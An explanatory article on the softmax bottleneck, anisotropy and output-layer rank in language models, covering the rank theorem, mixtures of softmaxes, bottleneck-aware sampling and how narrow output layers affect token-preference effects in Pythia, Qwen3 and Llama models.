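# The softmax bottleneck, anisotropy and representation degeneration in small and large language models

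## How a language model turns a vector into next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every *token* that could come next. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model scores all of them from a single vector with far fewer coordinates, usually between a few hundred and several thousand. This mismatch limits the next-token distributions the model can express, a limit called the *softmax bottleneck*. The vectors inside trained models also tend to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading over the available space (*anisotropy*), and the crowding can grow during training (*representation degeneration*). Researchers disagree about how much harm the bottleneck and the crowding do, whether they affect small models more, and what causes them.

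The disagreement bears on findings that favouring one token also shifts the probability of an apparently unrelated one. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told models that they loved a particular number and then measured how likely they were to name each of 18 animals as their favourite. These probabilities depended on the number. Such *token-preference effects* drew attention as a possible explanation of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from training data that never mentions the trait. An output layer with too few coordinates could produce these effects, but so could several other mechanisms.

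### Logits and softmax

Write $V$ for the vocabulary size and $d$ for the width, the number of coordinates in the vector from which the model predicts. The model's layers turn the context into that vector, the final hidden state $h$. The output layer is a $V \times d$ matrix $W$ with one row per token, the token's *output vector* $w_i$. Multiplying gives one score, or *logit*, per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

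$$z = Wh, \qquad z_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

$W$ is also called the unembedding or the language modeling head. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) uses "language modeling head".

For example, suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden state with two coordinates. The hidden state starts at $(1, 2)$ and then moves by $(0.5, 0.5)$, in the direction of the output vector for "owl".

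| Token | Output vector | Logit at (1, 2) | Probability | Logit at (1.5, 2.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 1) | 3 | 57.0% | 4 | 62.7% |
| seven | (2, 0) | 2 | 21.0% | 3 | 23.1% |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | 21.0% | 2.5 | 14.0% |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1.0% | −1.5 | 0.3% |

"Owl" becomes more likely, as intended, but so does "seven". The logit of "cat" rises, yet its probability falls, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and the logits of the two main competing tokens rose more.

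Moving $h$ by $(-0.5, 1.5)$ instead raises the logit of "owl" by 1 and lowers that of "seven" by 1, but it also raises that of "cat" by 1.5. Two coordinates cannot set four logits independently. Here $(1,1) = (0,1) - (-1,0)$, so the logit of "owl" equals the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "the" for every $h$, and no shift can raise the logit of "owl" alone.

### Rank, singular values and cosine similarity

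The *rank* of a matrix is its number of independent directions. A $V \times d$ matrix with $d < V$ has rank at most $d$. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) stack the hidden states for all contexts into a matrix $H$ and write the logits as $HW^\top$, which also has rank at most $d$, however many contexts there are.

Rank counts a direction that barely matters the same as one that dominates, so singular values are more informative. They are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The toy matrix has two nonzero singular values, about 2.50 and 1.33. A real output layer might have a thousand, with one much larger than the rest. Its rank would then be a thousand, but for hidden states of ordinary spread, most of the variation in the logits would follow a single direction.

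Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths: 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors, −1 for opposite ones. For a set $H$ of vectors, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot give the usual measure of anisotropy, the average over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{A}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|^2 - |H|} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{h_i^\top h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

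The cosine between randomly drawn directions averages close to zero, and in a space of $d = 1{,}024$ dimensions the cosine of any one pair is rarely far from zero (the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.03). An average cosine of 0.5 among thousands of such vectors therefore means they are far from evenly spread.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of vectors, even though length affects the logits. In the toy model, "seven" and "cat" have the same cosine with "owl", 0.71, but the shift towards "owl" raised the probability of "seven" and lowered that of "cat", because the output vector of "seven" is twice as long. A high average cosine among output vectors is also not by itself evidence that a model has lost the ability to tell tokens apart. The four output vectors have an average cosine of −0.05. Adding $(3, 3)$ to each raises the average to 0.96, which puts them in a narrow cone.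 The probabilities do not change, because the addition raises every logit by the same amount and softmax cancels it.

### Three kinds of vector called "embeddings"

Much confusion in this literature comes from using one word for three kinds of vector. Each token has an *input vector*, which the first layer takes as input when the token occurs in the text, and an *output vector*, its row of $W$, which the model uses to score the token as a candidate for the next position. Both are parameters, fixed once training ends. The model computes a *hidden state* afresh for each context at each layer, so two occurrences of the same word can have quite different hidden states.

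Papers call all of these "embeddings", and even "output embeddings" is ambiguous. Godey and colleagues (2024) use it for final hidden states, while Godey and Artzi use it for the rows of $W$. A finding that "output embeddings are anisotropic" may therefore be about either the hidden states or the rows of $W$. The toy calculation about adding a common vector applies only to the rows of $W$.

### Weight tying

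Some models use one matrix for both input and output vectors, a practice known as *weight tying*, to reduce the number of parameters. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is a suite of untied models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In the smallest, the two token matrices hold about 73% of all parameters. At 2.8 billion parameters, they hold roughly 9%, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026).

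A tied model uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Lopardo and colleagues tested which use shapes the matrix more. They compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B by fitting a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one, then measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors for each token. The mean cosine was 0.719 for the untied output matrix and 0.525 for the untied input matrix. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave the same ordering. They attribute the bias toward the output matrix to the output side being next to the training loss and receiving much larger gradients early in training. Scaling up the input side's gradients reduced the bias. A tied matrix is therefore mostly an output matrix that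 also supplies the first layer's input, and any crowding of its rows affects both the model's input and its output.

Tying also complicates comparisons between small and large models. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) lists tied matrices for the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models and untied ones from 8B upwards, so a small Qwen3 model and a large one usually differ in tying as well as in width. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a similar split, with untied matrices at 8B and 14B but tied ones at 3B to keep the token matrices from dominating the parameter count. Not all model families follow this pattern, and *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists a tied 8B model from IBM's Granite family. The difference in tying matters for anisotropy because Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Machina and Mercer that Pythia's representations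 are less anisotropic than those of tied models. All Pythia models are untied, which makes them a safer choice for testing whether width has an effect.

### Widths and vocabularies of actual models

The six models below recur in the evidence. $V$ counts the rows of the output layer.

| Model | $d$ | $V$ | $V/d$ | Input and output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 50,304 | 65.5 | untied |
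| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 50,304 | 49.1 | untied |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 50,432 | 12.3 | untied |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 151,936 | 148.4 | tied |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 31.3 | untied |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | 15.7 | untied |

Published vocabulary sizes differ slightly between sources, mostly because an output layer has some rows for padding or reserved markers. The Pythia tokenizer has 50,254 tokens according to *Hidden Holes* (2024), fewer than the matrix has rows. The parameter counts in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) imply 50,304 rows for the two smaller Pythia models. Pythia-160M, for example, has 77,266,944 parameters in its two token matrices, which is 2 × 50,304 × 768. The figure for Pythia-6.9B comes from the configuration file of its v0 release, *pythia-6.9b-v0 / config.json*. The Qwen Team count 151,669 tokens and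 give no widths; the specification sheet *Qwen3-0.6B* lists a width of 1,024 and the larger row count. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a rounded 128,000 for Llama. Each of these discrepancies changes $V/d$ by less than one per cent.

The ratio of vocabulary size to width does not always fall as models grow, because newer models tend to have larger vocabularies. Qwen3-0.6B has the same width as Pythia-410M but three times the ratio. Llama-3.1-70B has ten times the parameters of Pythia-6.9B and twice its width, yet its ratio is still higher. Llama 3's developers, for instance, added 28,000 tokens to support languages other than English. Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to width, since Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have 2,048 coordinates and differ in depth.

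It is also unclear whether to judge a model by its width or by the ratio of its width to its vocabulary size. Godey and colleagues find the problem at widths below roughly 1,000, regardless of model size, whereas Godey and Artzi organize their measurements by the ratio. Qwen3-0.6B is borderline by width, as is Pythia-410M, but by the ratio it is by far the most constrained model in the table.

### Four readings of a token-preference effect

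Suppose that telling a small model to love a certain number makes it more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. There are four possible explanations, and they predict different results for wider models.

A narrow output layer may make the effect unavoidable. When $d$ is far below $V$, a model cannot raise one token without disturbing others, as the toy model could not raise "owl" alone. Such an effect is an *artifact of the bottleneck*, meaning that it would disappear if the output layer were wide enough and all else stayed the same. It should therefore weaken as $d$ grows at a fixed vocabulary, and return if someone narrows a wide model's output layer. The decline would have to be gradual, because every model in the table has at least twelve times as many tokens as coordinates. This explanation is incomplete, however, because a shortage of coordinates guarantees that some tokens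 move together but does not determine which ones. In the toy model, the side effect could change "seven" or "cat", depending on the shift, so a stable link between one number and one animal needs some further cause even in a narrow model.

Learned geometry is one possible cause, and it could operate even without a shortage of coordinates. Training may leave two output vectors pointing in similar directions because their tokens are similarly rare or appear in similar contexts. Extra coordinates would make it possible to separate the vectors, but training would not necessarily do so. If this is right, the effect should persist in wide models, and the cosine between the two vectors should still predict its strength.

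The effect may instead come from the layers below the output layer. Given a prompt about a number, they may build a hidden state that also favours owls, through associations unrelated to the similarity of the two rows of $W$. In that case, widening the output layer would not remove the effect, and output-vector similarity might no longer predict it. Copying the hidden state from one prompt's computation into another's should also transfer the animal preference. Velmurugan ran this kind of test in Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, and kept it separate from the measurement of output-vector similarity because the two explanations need separate evidence.

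Lastly, the measurement itself may produce the effect. Qwen3 splits a multi-digit number into several tokens, so a researcher has to combine several scores into one. When Velmurugan averaged the scores per token and pooled numbers of one, two and three digits, Qwen3-1.7B showed a correlation of +0.233 between numbers and animals. After controlling for the number of digits, the correlation was −0.032. An effect like this depends on the tokenizer and the scoring rule, and has no reason to depend on width. It can be mistaken for an effect of scale if the small and large models being compared have different vocabularies.

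More than one of these can hold at once, and comparing two released models rarely isolates any of them. Llama-3.1-70B has twice the width of Llama-3.1-8B and the same vocabulary, but it also has 80 layers instead of 32. A cleaner test would vary only the rank of the output layer. Godey and Artzi did this in a study of training speed, building $W$ as the product of two thinner matrices on top of identical layers of width 4,096. If a token-preference effect were equally strong in such models at every rank, from very low to full, the bottleneck could not be its cause.

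## The view that a narrow output layer cannot express natural language

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that a language model with a narrow output layer cannot match the true next-token distribution in every context, however powerful the network below that layer is. Their argument relies on a short, easily proved theorem about matrices and a hypothesis about natural language that does not follow from the theorem.

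### The rank theorem

Suppose each of $N$ contexts has a true next-token distribution that gives every token a nonzero probability. Let $A$ be the $N \times V$ matrix of the logarithms of these probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token.

Now build the same matrix for a model. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p(i \mid c) = h_c \cdot w_i - \log Z_c, \qquad Z_c = \sum_j e^{h_c \cdot w_j}$$

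The terms $h_c \cdot w_i$ form the matrix $HW^\top$, whose rank is at most $d$. Subtracting $\log Z_c$ from every entry in row $c$ is the same as subtracting a matrix of rank one, so the model's matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most $d + 1$. If $A$ has a higher rank, the model's distribution must be wrong for at least one context. More data, more layers or longer training would not remove this limit.

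The proof uses a finite number of contexts, but the result also holds for an infinite language. *MultiHashFormer* (2026), which restates the result, points out that one can always take a finite subset of such a language.

Yang and colleagues also proved a sharper version, using the fact that adding a constant to a whole row of logits doesn't change the softmax output. A sufficiently powerful model can match the true distributions exactly if and only if some choice of row constants reduces the rank of $A$ to $d$ or less. Row constants can change the rank by at most one. They can always turn one column into zeros, so a width of $V - 1$ is enough for any language.

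### An example with three tokens

Suppose $d = 1$, so the hidden state and each output vector are single numbers, and the output layer has no per-token bias. The true distribution is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in one context and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) in another.

In the context that favours token 1, tokens 2 and 3 are equally likely, so $h w_2 = h w_3$. The hidden state $h$ cannot be zero, because all three tokens would then be equally likely. Therefore $w_2 = w_3$. But in the context that favours token 2, that token is eight times as likely as token 3, which requires $h(w_2 - w_3) = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$. This is impossible for any hidden state if $w_2 = w_3$, so the model cannot produce both distributions.

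With only two rows, $A$ has rank 2, which equals $d + 1$, so only the sharper version of the theorem rules this case out. Adding a third context, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), raises the rank to 3, and the simple version is enough. A model with two coordinates could produce all three distributions. Its three output vectors would point 120 degrees apart, and in each context the hidden state would point towards the vector of the most probable token.

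How wrong does the one-dimensional model have to be? Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, worked out what a model does when it cannot match the truth. For a fixed $W$, the prediction $\hat{p}$ with the lowest cross-entropy (the usual training loss) has the same average output vector as the true distribution $p^*$:

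$$\sum_i \hat{p}_i w_i = \sum_i p^*_i w_i$$

The best available prediction is the most evenly spread distribution that has the same average output value as the true distribution. For example, if three tokens have output values 1, −1 and 0, and their true probabilities in the context that favours token 1 are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the true average is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The best available prediction is about (0.75, 0.05, 0.20), which also averages 0.7. It is nearly right for token 1, but gives token 2 half its true probability and token 3 twice its true probability.

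### Why natural language might have a high rank

The theorem only matters if the matrix $A$ for real language has a rank well above the model's width. Yang and colleagues thought it did. Models of the time were a few hundred coordinates wide, while the rank of $A$ could in principle be as high as the vocabulary size, on the order of 100,000.

In "Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck", Yang et al. gave three reasons to expect that $A$, the matrix of true next-token log-probabilities across contexts, has a high rank. The first is that next-token distributions depend on context in subtle ways: "north" is likely to precede "korea" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. The second is that if $A$ had a low rank, a few hundred basic patterns, added and subtracted in different proportions, would generate the predictions for every context. They knew of no concept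 in linguistics or cognitive science corresponding to such patterns. The third is that their higher-rank model performed better. They called the claim a hypothesis and said it would be difficult to prove because nobody has access to the true distribution.

Even if the hypothesis is right, a high rank need not do much damage. Slight irregularities could give $A$ full rank while a few hundred directions still accounted for nearly all of it. The size of the unavoidable error depends on the singular values that the model has no room for. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard bound for a model matrix $A'$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $A$ from largest to smallest:

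$$\lVert A - A' \rVert_F^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i \ge d+2} \sigma_i^2$$

The left side adds up the squared errors in all the log-probabilities. Ganea and colleagues pointed out that this measure puts a lot of weight on rare tokens. Doubling a probability of one in a million counts as much as doubling a probability of 10%, although the second change affects the generated text far more. Yang and colleagues' argument therefore leaves open how much a given width worsens the model's predictions, which Godey and colleagues later tried to measure on real text.

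### The parallelogram argument

The rank theorem guarantees that some error exists but does not show which one. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, described a kind of context that causes errors. In one example, a jester must bow first to either the woman or the king, and the text stops just before naming his choice. The next word should be "woman" or "king", but GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, may rank "queen" above "woman".

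Their explanation is that the output vectors of the four words "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" tend to form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man. The logits then obey the same equation for every hidden state:

$$z_{\text{king}} + z_{\text{woman}} = z_{\text{queen}} + z_{\text{man}}$$

If "king" and "woman" both score above a given level, at least one of "queen" and "man" must as well. The same relation holds for probabilities, with multiplication in place of addition: $p_{\text{king}} \, p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{queen}} \, p_{\text{man}}$. So "king" and "woman" cannot both have a probability above 25%, even in a context where they are the only sensible choices.

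Chang and McCallum generalized this to any set of output vectors that are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Some subset of those tokens can never all have logits that are positive and higher than those of the rest. They also covered the realistic case of an approximate parallelogram. In their illustration, the two sums of output vectors differ by a vector of length at most 0.01 and the hidden state has length at most 20, so the two sums of logits can differ by at most 0.2. That raises the probability ceiling for "king" and "woman" from 25% to only about 26%.

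This limit comes from the learned geometry of the output vectors, so a wider layer need not remove it. A model with thousands of coordinates would have the same problem if training gave it the same parallelogram. Training might do so because contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, which pushes the difference between the vectors in each pair towards the same value. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) adds that a model cannot rearrange its output vectors when an ambiguous sentence requires it.

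### Output layers with a higher rank

Yang and colleagues considered simply widening the model. They rejected the idea because an output layer as wide as the vocabulary would need $V^2$ parameters, and because earlier work on recurrent networks, the dominant design before transformers, had found no benefit beyond several hundred coordinates. They proposed a *mixture of softmaxes* instead. For each context $c$, the model computes $K$ different vectors $h_{c,k}$, applies the same $W$ and softmax to each, and averages the resulting distributions with weights $\pi_{c,k}$ that also depend on the context:

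$$p(i \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{c,k} \, \frac{e^{h_{c,k} \cdot w_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_{c,k} \cdot w_j}}$$

Averaging the probabilities from several softmaxes raises the rank, because the logarithm of a sum of softmaxes is no longer a linear function of a hidden state plus a constant. Averaging the vectors before the softmax would not raise it, because their average still has $d$ coordinates.

In the three-token example, with output values of 1, −1 and 0, a hidden state of 10 puts nearly all the probability on token 1, while a hidden state of 0 gives each token a third. Mixing these two distributions in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3 gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Using −10 instead of 10 gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so a mixture can produce both distributions with one coordinate. But a higher rank does not make every distribution available. The logit of token 3 always lies between the other two, so no mixture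 can give token 3 more than half the probability, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) still cannot be produced.

In 2017, experiments by Yang and colleagues appeared to strongly support the theory. On Penn Treebank, a small news corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities of an ordinary model with 400 coordinates had rank 400, while those of a mixture of 15 softmaxes with 280 coordinates had rank 9,981. The mixture also lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 on Penn Treebank, and from 42.8 to 37.1 on a much larger corpus, 1B Word. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a value of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. In a control experiment, the models predicted single characters instead of words. There were far fewer distinct characters than coordinates, and the mixture brought no gain.

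Perplexity also improved from 58.6 to 56.0 as the number of softmaxes rose from 3 to 15 and the rank from 6,467 to 9,981. This comparison cannot separate the effect of higher rank from the effect of more softmaxes.

Later researchers looked for more efficient ways to raise the rank. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, noted that the bottleneck arises because the logarithm cancels the exponential in softmax. They multiplied each exponential by a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which makes the log-probabilities nonlinear without adding parameters. On Penn Treebank, this raised the rank from 402 to 4,640. Their other results fit the theory less well. Replacing the exponential with a sigmoid alone gave a rank of only 1,304 but a slightly better perplexity, 48.9 against 49.2. ReLU gave the highest rank of the single-layer alternatives, 8,243, but failed to train properly.

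Ganea and colleagues let the model learn an increasing function $f$ and applied it to every logit before the softmax. In the three-token example, a function that is almost flat below zero and equals $\ln 8$ at 1 would give very nearly (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for a hidden state of 1 and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for −1. An increasing function preserves the order of the logits, however, so token 3 could still never come first. They trained this layer and the alternatives on the same recurrent network, except that they took the WikiText-2 perplexity of the mixture from the original paper:

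| Output layer | Penn Treebank: perplexity | Seconds per pass over the data | WikiText-2: perplexity | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.37 | 60 | 65.22 | 120 |
| Learned function | 57.25 | 70 | 64.86 | 150 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 56.43 | 150 | 63.33 | 550 |

The learned function achieved more than half of the mixture's improvement on Penn Treebank but only about a fifth on WikiText-2. In Ganea and colleagues' timings, the mixture was 2.5 times slower than a linear layer on one corpus and 4.6 times slower on the other, although they describe it as requiring several orders of magnitude more computation.

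Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, then tested whether rank was responsible for the gains. They built a large family of output functions that produced log-probability matrices of many ranks. Rank and perplexity were only fairly weakly correlated, and they concluded that a high rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for better perplexity. This weakens the perplexity gains as evidence that language needs a high rank, but it does not affect the theorem.

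Chang and McCallum offered a different explanation for why mixtures help, which is that several vectors can each approach a different plausible word, such as "woman" and "king", without passing through "queen". Their *multi-facet softmax* computes the vectors from several positions and layers so that they can vary more independently. In one of the softmaxes, it also divides the vocabulary into groups and uses a different vector for each group. If "queen" is in a different group from the other three words, the parallelogram no longer constrains that softmax. They report that, on GPT-2 and BERT, their method improves perplexity about twice as much as an ordinary mixture does.

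### Using the output layer to find distorted tokens

Finlayson and colleagues left the model unchanged and used $W$ to work out which of its probabilities the bottleneck might have distorted. Programs that generate text usually discard every token whose probability falls below a threshold and sample from the rest. A threshold cannot remove a bad token while keeping a good one with a lower probability.

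Their method starts from Ganea and colleagues' result that, once a model has minimized its loss, its predicted distribution has the same average output vector as the true one. The true distribution is unknown, but it must be one of those with that average. For each token, the method searches these distributions for one that gives the token zero probability. If none exists, the token must be possible in the true distribution. If one exists, the token's probability may be a by-product of the bottleneck, and the sampler rejects the token. To narrow the search, Finlayson and colleagues also assume that a token's true probability is at most a chosen multiple of the probability the model gives it.

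In their example, a model with one coordinate has output values of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29 for tokens 1, 2 and 3, and it predicts probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. With a maximum factor of 1.9, the distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) satisfies both conditions, so token 1 may have a true probability of zero. No distribution that satisfies both conditions gives zero to token 2 or token 3. The sampler therefore rejects token 1, although its predicted probability is 33%, and keeps token 3, whose predicted probability is 17%.

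Similarly, when GPT-2 XL predicted the next token after "Taylor", the method rejected the fragment "Sw", which had a probability of 0.22%, but kept "Hanson", which had 0.17%. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the high probability of "Swift", the model's top prediction at 43%, also raised that of "Sw" because the two tokens' output vectors are aligned.

The full search took more than a minute per token, so Finlayson and colleagues kept only about 20 of the most important directions of $W$, which cut the time to about a second. Across four sizes of GPT-2, no sampling method was consistently best on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. With strict thresholds, the new method beat its ordinary counterpart at every size, by 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100. Human judges preferred it only narrowly, by 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another.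 Adding more directions of $W$ improved the MAUVE score, which Finlayson and colleagues regard as direct evidence that the bottleneck causes errors. The method assumes that the model has reached the lowest possible loss in each context, and a poorly trained model would violate this assumption for reasons unrelated to its width.

### Why large models kept the linear layer

The Pythia, Qwen3 and Llama models all use a plain linear output layer, probably in part because the alternatives take more computation. A mixture of 15 softmaxes with Llama 3's vocabulary would need about 1.9 million scores for every position in a text instead of 128,256. The linear layer also became less restrictive as models grew from 400 coordinates to several thousand, and the findings of Parthiban and colleagues gave developers little reason to use more computation to increase rank for its own sake.

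Lack of benefit is probably not the whole explanation, because Chang and McCallum count mixtures among the few changes to the transformer that had proved effective, citing Narang and colleagues (2021). Finlayson and colleagues proposed that ordinary sampling hides the problem. They proved that if a model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than $\delta$, it never overestimates any probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. A threshold at that level removes every token that is impossible in the true distribution, including any whose probability the bottleneck has raised. This could explain why generated text reads well despite the limit, but not why developers accepted a worse training loss, if there was one, because they compute the loss from the full distribution before sampling.

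## The view that the rank limit spares the likely tokens

The rank theorem makes some errors unavoidable, but they hardly affect the text a model writes if they fall only on very unlikely tokens. Several recent results show that even a very narrow output layer can give the likely tokens their correct probabilities.

### Two coordinates are enough for the top token

Godey and Artzi prove that a model of width 2 can give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision and for any vocabulary size. Their proof places the output vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1. In a context where token $i$ is the most likely, the hidden state points in the direction of $w_i$ and has length $\alpha$. The logits are then

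$$z_i = \alpha, \qquad z_j = \alpha \cos\theta_{ij} < \alpha$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two output vectors. At $\alpha = 0$ every token has probability $1/V$. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability of token $i$ rises smoothly towards 1. The true probability of the most likely token always lies between these two values, so some length gives the right answer. Greedy decoding, which always outputs the top token, would therefore work perfectly. A width of 1 is not enough, because only the tokens with the highest and lowest output values could ever come first.

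The proof shows what is possible, but its construction would be impractical in a real model. Pythia-160M has 50,304 rows in its output matrix. If that many token vectors were evenly spaced around the circle, neighbouring vectors would be about 0.007 degrees apart. Giving the top token a probability of 90% would then require a hidden state of length about 370 million. Nearly all of the remaining 10% would go to the token's two neighbours on the circle, whatever the context.

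Extra width removes most of this problem. In 768 dimensions, randomly drawn output vectors of length 1 are almost perpendicular to one another, and a hidden state of length 13 is enough to reach the same 90%. The remaining 10% is spread thinly over the whole vocabulary.

### From one token to many

Many contexts have more than one sensible continuation. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, consider contexts in which $k$ tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible. They prove that a width of $2k$ is enough to represent every such distribution, whichever $k$ tokens it contains. Their proof uses a classical result about polytopes, which can be restated with polynomials. Give each token a different number $x_i$ and the output vector $(x_i, x_i^2, \dots, x_i^{2k})$. The hidden state then holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and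 the logit of each token is the value of that polynomial at $x_i$. To select a set $S$ of $k$ tokens, choose

$$q(x) = -\beta \prod_{s \in S} (x - x_s)^2$$

This is zero for the tokens in $S$ and negative for all others. The output vectors omit the constant term, but softmax cancels constants. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of every token outside $S$ goes to zero. For $k = 1$ the polynomial is a parabola, which serves the same purpose as the circle. The $k$ tokens need not be equally likely. A small further change to the hidden state can set their relative probabilities, and a large enough $\beta$ outweighs the effect of that change on the other tokens.

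No arrangement of output vectors can do better for every set of tokens. By Radon's theorem, any $d + 2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. When the hulls of two groups of output vectors overlap, the tokens in one group cannot all outscore the tokens in the other. Chang and McCallum's parallelogram is an example with four tokens, since the midpoint between "king" and "woman" is also the midpoint between "queen" and "man". If training produces such a relation, a model of width 768 can fail to score two likely tokens above all the others, even though its width would allow 384.

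In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a randomly initialized output matrix can give the top $m$ tokens accurate probabilities for rather large values of $m$. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. They conclude that the bottleneck may not significantly limit large language models.

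Random vectors work because they barely interfere with one another. A post on the forum LessWrong, *neural networks learn bloom filters*, outlines a proof from a paper it calls "The Softmax Bottleneck", apparently Basri and Jacobs's. The proof takes the $m$ chosen rows of the output matrix, $W_S$, and solves for the shortest hidden state that gives those tokens the desired logits $z_S$:

$$h = W_S^\top (W_S W_S^\top)^{-1} z_S$$

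It then shows, under some simplifying assumptions, that every other token very probably has a lower logit. Multiplying the hidden state by a large number makes the probability of those tokens negligible.

A rough calculation indicates how large $m$ can be. Suppose the output vectors are random and the $m$ chosen tokens all have logits close to $t$. The logits of the other tokens then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $t\sqrt{m/(d-m)}$, and the largest of them is about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ standard deviations above zero. It stays below $t$ if

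$$m < \frac{d}{1 + 2\ln V}$$

This is an estimate for a typical set of tokens and not Basri and Jacobs's own bound. But it resembles a second theorem by Zucchet and colleagues, in which the width required for random output vectors is proportional to $k \log(V/k)$.

| Model dimensions | $d$ | $V$ | Any set of tokens, ideal output vectors ($d/2$) | Typical set, random output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
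| Pythia-160M | 768 | 50,304 | 384 | about 34 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 50,304 | 512 | about 45 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 151,936 | 512 | about 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 2,048 | about 167 |

Vocabulary size has little effect on the estimate because it enters only through its logarithm. Qwen3-0.6B has three times as many tokens per coordinate as Pythia-410M, yet its estimate is only about 10% lower. Width is therefore a better guide to a model's ability to represent likely tokens than the ratio of vocabulary size to width.

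In most contexts 34 tokens are probably enough, but not in all. Godey and Artzi found that Llama-3.1-8B has a non-negligible number of contexts with an entropy above 5. If they used natural logarithms, an entropy of 5 is equivalent to a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens. That is near the estimate for Llama's width and far above the estimate for Pythia-160M.

A trained network must also find suitable hidden states. According to the LessWrong post, real networks probably do not compute the hidden state used in the proof, which requires inverting a different matrix for each context. The post describes a small network that learned another method. The network received a mixture of vectors for several tokens and had to give those tokens equal probability. It learned to assign each token a few coordinates, switch on every coordinate belonging to a token in the mixture, and score tokens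 by how many of their coordinates were on. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. When the tokens in the mixture together covered all the coordinates of an unrelated token, that token received about the same probability as they did. This error is rare but large, and the token it favours depends on the arbitrary assignment of coordinates. The post gives no evidence that large language models use such a method.

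### Tokens that can never come first

With some output layers, greedy decoding can never produce certain tokens. Suppose the toy model with the tokens "owl", "seven", "cat" and "the" has a fifth token, "ox", whose output vector $(1, 0.5)$ is the average of the vectors for "seven" $(2, 0)$ and "cat" $(0, 1)$. The logit of "ox" is then always the average of their logits, so it can never be higher than both, and the probability of "ox" can never exceed one third.

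If a token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, its logit is a weighted average of theirs and cannot be the highest. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey described this problem in 2020 and found evidence of it in small language models, although it began to fade as they increased the width to 200. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such tokens *unargmaxable* and reports a search for them in 150 public models. For each token, a quick search looked for a hidden state that would give it the highest logit. If that failed, a slower exact method either found one or proved that none existed within a realistic range. The exact method also covered output layers that add a fixed bias to each token's logit, unlike the simple convex-hull test.

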